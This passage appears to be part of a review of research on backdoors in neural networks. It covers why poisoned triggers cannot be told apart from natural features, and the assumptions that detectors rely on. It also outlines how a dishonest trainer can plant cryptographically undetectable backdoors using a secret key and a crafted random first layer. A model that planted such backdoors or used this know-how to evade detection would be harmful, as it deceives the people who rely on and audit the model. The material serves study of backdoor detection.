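Suppose that 50 of the photographs labelled "dog" contain a red ball, and a network learns to treat red balls as evidence of a dog. An attacker may have added the balls, or they may have been there when the photographs were taken. If both histories would produce the same data set, no calculation on the data can tell which one occurred. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

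A defender therefore has to make some assumption about the data. Tran and colleagues assume that the clean and poisoned groups have well-separated averages, and Peri and colleagues assume that clean images mostly have neighbours with the same label. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and use this to derive a detector with guarantees. It is unclear whether this approach would work for a hidden trigger, which appears in the training data only through the features of a particular extractor.

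*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows that some natural patterns act as backdoor triggers in networks that nobody poisoned. Under activation clustering, sets of images that included these patterns looked no more suspicious than clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious.

#### When the attacker trains the network

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable even to a user who has the whole network. A dishonest trainer builds the network and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer slightly alter any input so that the network misclassifies it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no test that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish this network from one trained honestly. When the user can inspect the weights, the proof covers only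 networks with one hidden layer. The trainer can follow the prescribed training algorithm exactly and tamper only with its random numbers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a July 2026 paper, extend the idea to deep networks and to tests with unlimited computing power. They need three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m.
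- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The trainer picks a secret pattern z that raises some input numbers by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, then draws the random matrix so that it maps z almost to zero. Another such pattern would typically change each output of the first layer by about √n, but z barely changes them, so x and x + z get nearly the same output for every input x.

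This is a feature collision that the trainer has built in. It makes the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but does not flip labels as a trigger does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can find a comparable collision in a reasonable time.

The honest and backdoored networks can in principle be distinguished better than by chance. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the statistical distance between them is √(m/n), or 0.1 for n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs. Ignoring those factors, the best possible test would identify the backdoored network 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

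In both papers, the attacker trains the network and chooses its random numbers. In a hidden-trigger attack, the victim does both, and the attacker only contributes some of the training images. The proofs therefore do not show that poisoned data could create a backdoor that is equally hard to detect.
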